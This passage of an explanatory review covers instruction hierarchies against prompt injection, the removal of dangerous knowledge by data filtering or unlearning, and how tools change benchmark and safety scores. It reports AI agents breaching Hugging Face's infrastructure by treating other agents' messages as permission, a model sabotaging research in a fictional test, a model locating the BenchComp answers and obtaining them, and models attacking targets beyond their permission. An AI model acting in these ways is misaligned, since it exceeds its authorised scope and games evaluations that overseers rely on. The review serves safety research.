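A model also needs a rule about which instructions to obey when they conflict. Wallace and colleagues proposed one in 2024, called the instruction hierarchy, which ranks messages by their source. In OpenAI's current version, the provider's system messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages, and results from tools such as a search engine.

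Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking with sets. Let $R_0$ contain every possible response, and let $A_i$ contain the responses that fit the instructions of source $i$, counting from the highest rank down. The responses still allowed after source $i$ are

$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap A_i$$

as long as the two sets share at least one response. If they share none, the model ignores source $i$ on that point and $R_i$ stays equal to $R_{i-1}$.

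Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the developer asks for replies in French. The model can follow both instructions, so it should reply in French without revealing the PIN. If the user then asks for the PIN, no reply can satisfy all three instructions, and the model should ignore the user's request. It should also ignore any instruction in a retrieved page to reveal the PIN.

A developer cannot establish this ranking just by writing it in the prompt. The written ranking is itself an instruction in the context, and a web page can contain text that contradicts it. To follow the developer's ranking, the model must already give the developer's message more authority than the page. Markers in the context show where each message came from, but training determines how the model treats them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training also fixes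 the number of ranks, because it sets the role labels. A model that learned four roles has no separate rank for, say, a message from another agent.

Models that follow a rule well on its own often stop following it when another message contradicts it. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) found that compliance fell sharply in such cases, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that recent tests of commercial models have shown the instruction hierarchy to be brittle.

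Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini to respect the ranking. They used simple tasks, such as never writing a certain word, so that a short program could check each answer. During training, another model wrote conflicting lower-ranked messages and revised them until they were hard for the current version to resist. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything.

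| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to people who kept revising their attempts | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in tool results, internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Share of chat comparisons won against o1 | 71% | 66% |

The training tasks could not include jailbreaks, because a program cannot grade those reliably. Yet the model became much better at following a supplied safety policy and stayed about as helpful. So a written policy can work well if training has taught the model to give it authority. But when an attacking model was trained against the finished one, its success rate gradually climbed, though more slowly when a second model checked the answers.

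Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that this training data lacked conflicts between two whole tasks. Most existing examples set a restriction against a request or another restriction. In one of their examples, the system message asks the model to wrap the user's message in a pair of tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right response wraps the user's sentence in tags without following the instruction in it.

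They trained two open models with 9 and 12 billion parameters on 9,544 such puzzles and measured

$$\text{conflict resistance} = \frac{\text{score with a conflicting instruction}}{\text{score without one}}$$

The average rose by 34.3 points for the smaller model and 19.4 for the larger one on realistic tasks that did not resemble the puzzles. In one test, a model had to analyse a software repository whose description file contained a command to install something. The original model tried to run the installer, while the trained one summarised the repository and asked before installing anything. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than 2 points. The researchers did not test attacks designed specifically against their models.

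They connect their work to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override security rules in their system messages, even though those rules were in their context the whole time.

### Changing, checking and paying for rules

Rules supplied in the prompt are the easiest to change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that developers who use gpt-oss-safeguard can edit the policy whenever they need to. Changing a policy in the weights requires new training examples, more training and fresh tests, and traces of the old rule may remain. Automation may reduce this work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that worked on ten alignment failures, with results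 the company calls early positive signals. The study did not test whether the improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks.

An auditor can read a supplied policy and compare it with each decision. OpenAI's deliberative method also produces written reasoning that the auditor can inspect, while a model trained on a constitution may act on it without citing it. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, however, and OpenAI warns that the safeguard models' reasoning can include invented content that does not match the policy they were given. There may also be less reasoning to inspect in future, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Training can also make an auditor's tests less reliable. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like their own tests improved the scores without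 reducing misbehaviour on separate audits.

A model has to process the rules in its prompt every time they are supplied. A 2,000-token policy applied to a million messages adds 2 billion tokens of reading, before any reasoning. By comparison, the advice examples for Claude came to 3 million tokens, used once in training. This comparison leaves out the work of writing and testing the examples, and the two methods do different jobs, but training seems more efficient for rules that apply to every message and rarely change. With deliberative alignment, the model doesn't need to read the policy in each prompt, but it still uses tokens to reason about it.

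### Cases nobody foresaw and text that is not there

No policy covers every case. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Deliberative Alignment* distinguishes knowing the rules from following them as their authors would want. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's method can help a well-intentioned model avoid mistakes within a written framework, but would only help a badly aligned one do the wrong thing more effectively. In the comments, one reader asks what a model should do when an action has a small chance of breaking a major rule and the alternative will almost certainly break a minor one. Another describes machinery whose operators sometimes have to exceed the manual's limits to prevent a disaster, using knowledge nobody has written down.

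Such cases favour teaching reasons, as Anthropic tries to do, and the success of the advice examples is some evidence that reasons carry over to new situations. OpenAI also reports good generalisation, and no study covered here compares the two methods on the same model. A model that reads its policy at run time still has to rely on judgement from its weights where the policy has gaps.

If the prompt contains no policy, a safeguard model falls back on the training it inherited from gpt-oss. When used as a chatbot, the larger safeguard model avoided unsafe answers to requests for self-harm instructions 83% of the time on OpenAI's harder test, compared with 91% for the original model. Rules in the weights are always present, but as with stored facts, the model may not use them without the right cue. In a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the AI in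 the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then relied less on its safety training and more on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

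## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model that can search

Some developers try to keep certain dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, so that safety depends less on the model refusing to reveal it. Refusals can fail when a user words a request cleverly, and anyone who can download the weights can train the refusals away. Knowledge that the weights never held is harder to extract. However, a model with a search tool may find the same information online.

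Developers have three main ways to remove knowledge:

| Method | When it happens | What may stay in the weights | How the knowledge can come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the pretraining text | Before the model learns | Whatever the filter missed or the model can infer | Long training on the missing text, or a page in the context |
| Unlearning | After pretraining | Much of the knowledge, in a form that is harder to reach | Short further training, or a page in the context |
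| Deleting database entries | At any time | Anything the model memorised despite having the database | A restored entry, or another source with the same fact |

### Models that never read the text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered text. They had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Their strong filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the main collection. A gentler filter sent such documents to a small classifier during the last stage of training, which let about half of them through. They replaced the dropped documents with other text, so every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

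The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to such threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. Filtering did not lower their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

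The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant text, over about 10,000 steps. The models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal states when it processes harmful text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

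A likely reason is that further training rarely changes a finished model's underlying abilities. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that it usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which a little more training can remove. A filtered model has no hidden ability to uncover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject. That is still affordable, since the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and a determined group could do far more.

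In a second test, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract in the context. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made models worse at answering even with the abstract in the context, so it complements filtering. But no defence, alone or combined, withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

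The researchers designed these questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. The result therefore shows that a filtered model can extract an answer from a page it is given, but not that it could find the page or combine information from several pages. The models had no chat training and were too weak to test as search agents.

### How filtering compares with unlearning

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. One version of the filter left medical tokens in the text but excluded them from the loss, much as training for limited memory language models excludes the facts they look up. The other version also replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

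They measured the effect by calculating how little training computation would make an unfiltered model equally bad at predicting medical text. For the largest model, replacing tokens had the same effect as cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000, while filtering whole documents matched a cut by a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models.

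Rathi and Radford also tested RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a trained model's internal states towards a random vector when it processes text on the unwanted subject. At first, RMU seemed to suppress medical knowledge far more than filtering did. But when they trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until each predicted it as well as the unfiltered model, the RMU model needed less training than the filtered one.

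| Method | Medical text needed to catch up, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 times |
| Excluding medical tokens from the loss | 3 times |
| Replacing medical tokens | 13 times |

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining as well as filtering it out. At intervals, they reversed the usual training step on medical text to make the model worse at predicting it. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as one trained with filtering alone.

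A model that knows nothing of a field may still be able to refuse all questions about it, although the example of bleach and ammonia suggested otherwise. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, and the one with replaced tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. They think it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. But filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, so a model that knows nothing of a field would probably be a poor judge of which search results within it are dangerous.

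Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. After safety training, models trained on text without toxic language have sometimes been easier to push into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge.

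### Filtering at larger scale

Anthropic has tried filtering on its own models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models from scratch. Accuracy on harmful multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The share of above-chance performance that remained was

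$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.67$$

so the filter removed about a third of it, with no significant drop on harmless tests. The absolute change is under 3 points because the unfiltered model did not know much either. Choosing the filter was also difficult. The classifier that did best on artificial examples was too expensive to run on everything, and when the researchers added it as a second check, filtering slightly raised the harmful score. They left open whether later training or text in the context could restore what the filter removed.

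Filtering produces a single model, which is a problem if vetted scientists need knowledge the public should not have. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) proposed GRAM, which gives each sensitive field its own removable group of neurons. When the model trains on virology, for example, it can use all its general knowledge, but only the virology group changes. With four fields, one training run yields 16 possible models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that deleting a group worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in Claude.

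The largest example comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported in October that the company had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the RL tasks. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. The 81% was still higher than the score of Moonshot's previous model.

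This effect is much weaker than in the biology and medicine experiments, though the tests differ too much for a close comparison. Finding flaws in software relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

### Deleting a row instead of editing the weights

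If a model looks a fact up instead of memorising it, an operator can remove the fact by deleting its database entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this with their limited memory language models on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The task is to make the model forget ten authors, or 5% of the data, without losing anything else. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never trained on those ten.

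The researchers deleted the ten authors' entries and left the weights alone. A statistical test then found no significant difference between the model's answers about these authors and those of a model that had never seen them (p > 0.05). The first model's other abilities did not change. By comparison, NPO, one of the best unlearning methods on this benchmark, retrains the model to move away from its original answers, and this reduced the model's general usefulness. Feldman and colleagues repeated the test with Co-LMLM, and deletion again worked without any loss.

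Deleting an entry from a datastore is cleaner than removing a fact from the weights, because an entry holds one fact and nothing else depends on it. The same parameters help to store many facts, so training a model to forget one author tends to damage what it knows about others. An operator can also check that an entry is gone, but nobody can inspect the weights and confirm that they no longer hold a fact.

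But deleting a fact from the database removes it from the model only if the weights never learned it. This holds for the invented authors, because their details appear nowhere else and the training loss excluded them. The weights can learn real facts in other ways. With the database switched off, Zhao and colleagues' largest model still wrote biographies in which 12.8% of the claims were accurate, close to the 14.0% of a standard model. Some of those claims may be safe guesses, but the researchers acknowledge that some knowledge remains.

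Their database also holds only facts about particular people, places and things. That suits people who want a company to delete their details, but dangerous expertise consists largely of methods and judgement, which can't easily be stored as database entries.

### If the web already holds the answer

The main argument against removal is that even if a developer filtered the training text perfectly, a model with a search tool could still read the missing information on a web page, as the test with abstracts showed. The developer would therefore need safeguards on the search or the answers. If those worked, they would protect an unfiltered model too, so the filtering would be unnecessary.

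Safeguards fail some of the time, but this argument assumes that they either work or do not. When a safeguard fails, a filtered model gives an attacker less help. An and colleagues found that models reading harmless documents sometimes add harmful details from their own weights. Filtering would remove those details, but no study covered here has repeated the experiment with a filtered model.

**Logging and filtering the search.** A company that runs its own model can record queries, block pages and investigate suspicious users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could also keep sensitive material in a separate database open only to trusted users. Blocking barely reduced the harmful answers of Zhan and colleagues' search agent, but that agent could still draw on its own knowledge. The same filters might do more for a model that lacks that knowledge.

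Rathi and Radford also predict that a filtered model would have to reason at length about what it found, which would give a monitoring system more to detect. This depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning. None of these controls helps with open-weight models, because whoever runs the model also controls the search.

**Tacit and scattered expertise.** Some laboratory skill comes only from practice and has never been written down, so a model cannot learn it from either pretraining or search. This is a reason to think all models are less dangerous, so it does not favour filtering. Scattered information is a better reason to filter, because pretraining can combine pieces that a searcher would have to collect one by one. However, GPT-5 did far better than weaker models on BrowseComp-Plus, where the evidence for each answer is spread over several documents, which suggests that collecting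 scattered information is becoming less of an obstacle.

**Too little background to use the results.** A model that does not know a field's vocabulary may not know what to search for, as in the question about two software flaws. The medical experiments offer some indirect support. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and a model that makes this mistake would probably write poor queries about them. But these models were small and had lost nearly all of medicine. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed much less, and the paper's models could easily use an abstract. To make a model too ignorant to use search results, a developer may have to remove a whole field, including the parts that doctors and researchers need.

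A capable model might also work out missing knowledge from the general science it still has. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from training on text that has passed a filter. Experiments on models with a few billion parameters cannot settle this, because such models are poor at original scientific reasoning.

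*Deep Ignorance* argued that a model probably adds little when a search tool can supply harmful information, because a person could use the tool without the model. Its lead author, Kyle O'Brien, has since withdrawn that argument, writing on the forum LessWrong that it reflected the chatbots of summer 2025 (O'Brien, 2026). O'Brien can already program but reports "tremendous uplift" from agents that run experiments around the clock. If agents help that much with work a person already understands, the danger lies partly in what a model can do with public information, and filtering does not directly address that.

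O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models and worries that companies treat it as a complete solution. The alternative would be a model that resists both learning the dangerous material and reasoning about it in context, even after retraining. Circuit breaking made a model resist reasoning about the material in context, but only until the researchers retrained it. O'Brien thinks a lasting method will need new science.

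## What test scores mean with and without tools

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did badly when answering biology questions from memory but well on questions that came with the relevant abstract, and both results are accurate. A closed-book score measures how much of the tested material a model has stored and can recall, and how willing it is to guess. An open-book score measures the model together with the search engine, the pages online that day, any other tools, and the number of tokens the tester allows.

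### How search can reorder two models

Suppose a model answers a share $C$ of questions correctly without search. With search, its score is

$$O = kC + g(1 - C)$$

where $k$ is the share of those answers that stay right and $g$ is the share of the other questions that search lets it answer. Since search sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one, $k$ is usually below 1. Here are two invented models on 100 questions:

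| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 50 | 35 |
| Of those, still right with search | 46 | 34 |
| Wrong without search, right with it | 20 | 42 |
| Right with search | 66 | 76 |
| Right with a worse search engine, which yields half as many new answers | 56 | 55 |

Model A stores more facts in its parameters than Model B, so it answers 15 more questions correctly without search. Model B is better at using search and leads by 10 questions when both models have it. With the worse search engine, Model A leads again by one question, although neither model has changed.

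Published scores give $C$ and $O$ but not $k$ and $g$. Model A could also have risen from 50 to 66 by losing 10 right answers and gaining 26. A developer who wants to know whether the model relies too readily on search results needs the results for each question.

### Paired scores for current models

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions in dozens of subjects. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the answers are easy to verify but cannot be found quickly on the internet. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored higher with tools (64.7%) than without them (56.8%), according to a summary page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The tools included web search and code execution, so search may not account for the whole gain.

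Claude Fable 5 gained less from tools than Mythos Preview did. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, which repeats Anthropic's figures, reports that Fable 5 scored 59.0% without tools, and a comparison table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 63.8% with tools. Fable 5 was therefore 2.2 points ahead of Mythos Preview without tools and 0.9 points behind with them. The two models may well be equal in both conditions, though, because sampling error on 2,500 questions is about two points either way for each score.

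Developers often publish only the score with tools. OpenAI's table lists 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) then reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The nine-point rise from Fable 5.1 could come from more knowledge, better reasoning, better searching or a larger budget, and scores with tools cannot show how much each contributed.

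The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives cleaner comparisons, because Anthropic ran three models itself with and without tools. The GDP.pdf benchmark contains 100 professional tasks that involve long, dense documents, and the score is the share of grading criteria that a model meets. In BenchCAD, a model writes code to recreate a three-dimensional object from images. The score measures how much the recreated shape overlaps with the original, and 1 is a perfect match. With tools, the models could run code on a computer and crop images.

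| Test | Tools | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP.pdf | No | 85.4% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| GDP.pdf | Yes | 85.1% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| BenchCAD | No | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.376 |
| BenchCAD | Yes | 0.843 | 0.821 | 0.675 |

Tools reversed the order of all three models on GDP.pdf. The gaps are small for a test with 100 tasks, so chance could explain some of the reversal. The BenchCAD result is more convincing. Without tools, Opus 5 and Fable 5 scored 0.01 apart, which is about the error that Anthropic expects from testing on a sample of the full set. With tools, Opus 5 led by 0.146. A buyer who saw only the scores from tests without tools would have thought the two models equally good at this task.

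### The software around the model, and the budget

Two testers can give the same model the same questions and still get very different scores. OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions about a large collection of old US Treasury bulletins. Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Claude Fable 5 scored 57.9% when Databricks, which made the test, supplied them as images. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which could explain some of the gap, but Anthropic says all models score substantially lower when they have to read the original files.

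An even larger difference came from how the software handles a model's earlier reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, Buntz (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. The higher score may better indicate what OpenAI's customers can get, but the lower one is fairer for comparing companies.

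The budget also affects scores, though spending more does not always raise them. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives figures for FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough for a real project to accept. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" effort setting and $44.70 at "max", yet it scored lower at max than at the second-highest setting. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at that setting and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium effort. It is unclear how much of the eight-point gap would remain if both models had the same budget.

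OpenAI reports the highest score that a model reached at any effort setting. This is a reasonable measure of the model's best performance, but it slightly inflates scores because the highest of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. A user who keeps the default setting will usually get worse results.

### How tests treat wrong answers and silence

On a closed-book test, a model that does not know an answer can guess or decline. Tests of factual accuracy differ in how they score guessing and declining, so they can rank the same models differently. For example, of two more invented models given 100 questions, one answers everything and gets 60 right, while the other gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40.

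| Scoring rule | Always answers | Often declines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions right | 60 | 50 |
| F1, as in SimpleQA Verified | 60 | 62.5 |
| Right answers minus wrong ones, as in AA-Omniscience | 20 | 40 |

The F1 score in SimpleQA Verified is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For the cautious model these are 50% and 83.3%, which gives an F1 of 62.5%. Declining to answer therefore lowers the score, but by less than a wrong answer does.

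AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test by Artificial Analysis, gives a point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. If $a$ is the share of questions a model gets right and $h$ is the share of the rest that it answers wrongly instead of declining, its score is

$$I = 100\,\bigl(a - h(1 - a)\bigr)$$

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that $h$ rose from 63.6% in Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% in Fable 5.1 while the overall score stayed level, so Fable 5.1 must have got more questions right. For example, if Fable 5 had got 60% right, Fable 5.1 would have needed about 62.1% to get the same score. Users might prefer the newer model if they can check its answers and the older one if they can't.

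Neither test measures whether an answer is faithful to a source. The FACTS Benchmark Suite, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, has separate parts for closed-book facts, search, images and grounding. In the grounding part, a model gets a document and must answer a request using only claims that the document supports. An answer can therefore fail because it adds a true fact from the model's weights. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score. It scored 76.4% on closed-book facts and 83.8% on search, but the difference doesn't measure the gain from search because the two parts use different questions.

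Safety refusals also complicate closed-book scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam and scored 53%. If those refusals counted as wrong answers, the model got about 58% of the remaining questions right, close to the 59.0% in Anthropic's figures. It ranked at or near the top when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the refused questions in its place, but dropped significantly when refusals counted as failures.

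A model can score far lower under all-or-nothing grading than with partial credit. On a set of legal tasks, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the grading criteria but met every criterion on only 19.1% of the tasks.

### When the answers are online

A search tool can also find the test itself. Researchers publish questions and answers so that others can repeat their work, and copies spread to discussion pages, papers and mirror sites. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak:

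- The search results include a page whose address names the benchmark or a question's identifier. The agent has not opened the page, but the search has already turned towards material about the test.
- The agent finds background to the question, such as the article from which someone wrote it. This narrows the search a great deal.
- The agent finds the question together with its answer and only has to copy it.

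The third kind invalidates the result. The second is harder to judge. If a question asks when a museum opened, finding the article that gives the year is the skill under test. But if the question is a puzzle that a model should solve by combining several clues, the model may find an article that already combines them.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues measured the third kind on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and the science test GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, search agents found a copy of the data set with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. The direct effect on a whole test's score is less than half a point, which is small but enough to matter when leading models are a point apart. The researchers also found signs that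 answers leaked from other sources.

Anthropic has responded by blocking sites, and its published list for Humanity's Last Exam has more than 70 entries that Claude may not open. The list includes obvious sources, such as Hugging Face, its mirrors and the exam's own site, but also homework-help sites, web archives, a translation service that can display other sites' pages, code search engines, and individual social media posts. Nobody could have written this list in advance, so testers probably found the leaks one at a time, and new ones will appear. Blocking also keeps Claude from web archives and translated pages that may be good sources for other questions.

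As a second check on Mythos Preview's score, another Claude model read the transcripts and flagged answers that seemed to come from pages about the exam. Confirmed cases counted as wrong. This may slightly understate Mythos Preview's ability, since it might have solved some of those questions without those pages.

A capable agent may also look for the test on purpose. In 2026, Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6, while working on BrowseComp questions, suspected it was taking a test, worked out which one, and obtained answers to it. This happened in very few cases and hardly affected the overall score. But a list of blocked pages guards mainly against accidental discovery and is weaker against a model that reasons about where the answers might be.

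Fresh questions avoid many of these leaks and can change scores considerably. *LiveBrowseComp* relies on recent facts for this reason. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and models may have learned about the older ones in training, so OpenAI also tested models on recent flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original test and 5.5% on flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 39.0%. Some of the drop may be because the new flaws are harder, but the original scores were clearly a poor predictor of performance on new flaws.

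Another solution is to keep the questions private, but testers still have to send them to the company that runs the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains ARC-AGI, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's policy would have required Anthropic to keep the questions.

### The web-search baseline for dangerous abilities

Closed-book tests of dangerous knowledge can mislead in both directions. A model may fail from memory but succeed after one search, so the test makes it look safer than it is. Or it may correctly recite something that any search engine would return, in which case the model adds little to the danger. For a decision about release, the useful quantity is the uplift, the difference the model makes to someone who can already search the web:

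$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{person, web, model}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{person, web})$$

If 10% of novices complete a task with the web alone and 12% complete it when they also have a model, the uplift is 2 percentage points. The uplift would be the same even if the model answered 90% of written questions on the subject correctly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that made this comparison in a real laboratory. The trial gave 153 novices a series of tasks that together model a virology procedure. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. In the first group 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the second, or about four people and five. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically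 significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on written biology tests did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is weak evidence that the models gave no help. That interval includes effects from a modest hindrance to more than double the success rate. So few people finished the series that only a very large effect on completion would have been detectable. The models also date from mid-2025, and today's agents can do much more of the planning and checking.

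The baseline is also becoming harder to define. Ordinary search engines now show answers written by language models, so a control group with normal web access is already using one. Researchers have to block those answers to measure the effect of language models in general, but should leave them in place to measure what one new model adds.

### Why a safety test without tools is not enough

Refusal rates measured in plain chat can greatly overstate how often a search agent will refuse, because retrieved pages weaken refusals in many models. Other failures can occur only with tools. OpenAI gave models very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and tested whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A chat test would have missed this difference, because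 a model that can only write text cannot attack the wrong computer.

Safeguards around the model can matter as much as training. On OpenAI's internal safety test for agents that operate a computer, where lower is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% alone and 4.3% with an automatic review that can block its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% alone and 1.8% with the review. The review reduced the gap between the models from almost 20 points to 2.5. Both conditions are worth testing, because a safeguard can fail or a developer can switch it off.

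Sometimes a model other than the one being tested writes the answer. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, the system can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this in about 8% of tasks in its June 2026 tests, mostly on science questions. A safety score for Fable 5 in that configuration is partly a score for Opus 4.8, and it does not apply to Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards.

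OpenAI warns that its test results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT produces, because the system prompt and available tools can differ. A developer making a safety claim should therefore repeat the test with the prompt, tools and safeguards that users will get, and again whenever it connects a new tool, even if the weights stay the same.

### What an evaluation should report

Outside reviewers have begun to examine developers' reporting as well as their models. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares how transparent and verifiable the system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. Five details matter most when reporting scores that depend on tools, and developers have already published good examples of each.

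| Detail | Published example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in both conditions | Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam: 56.8% without tools, 64.7% with them | To separate what the model can do alone from what the system adds |
| Tools | Web search, page fetching and code execution in the same test | A gain from code says little about search |
| Budget | Up to 3 million tokens per question in that test, with the context condensed every 50,000 | A longer search may find more and costs more |
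| Date | Anthropic retested older models on the August 2026 version of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use | Web pages and test questions change |
| Blocked sites | Anthropic's list for Humanity's Last Exam | Other testers can repeat the result and look for leaks |

Token limits alone may not show how much money and time a result took. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* therefore also reports an average of $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task on its main set of tests, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for similar models.

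For tests with public questions, developers could also publish which questions the model got right with and without search. Readers could then count how many answers search corrected and how many it made wrong, which they can't work out from the two average scores.
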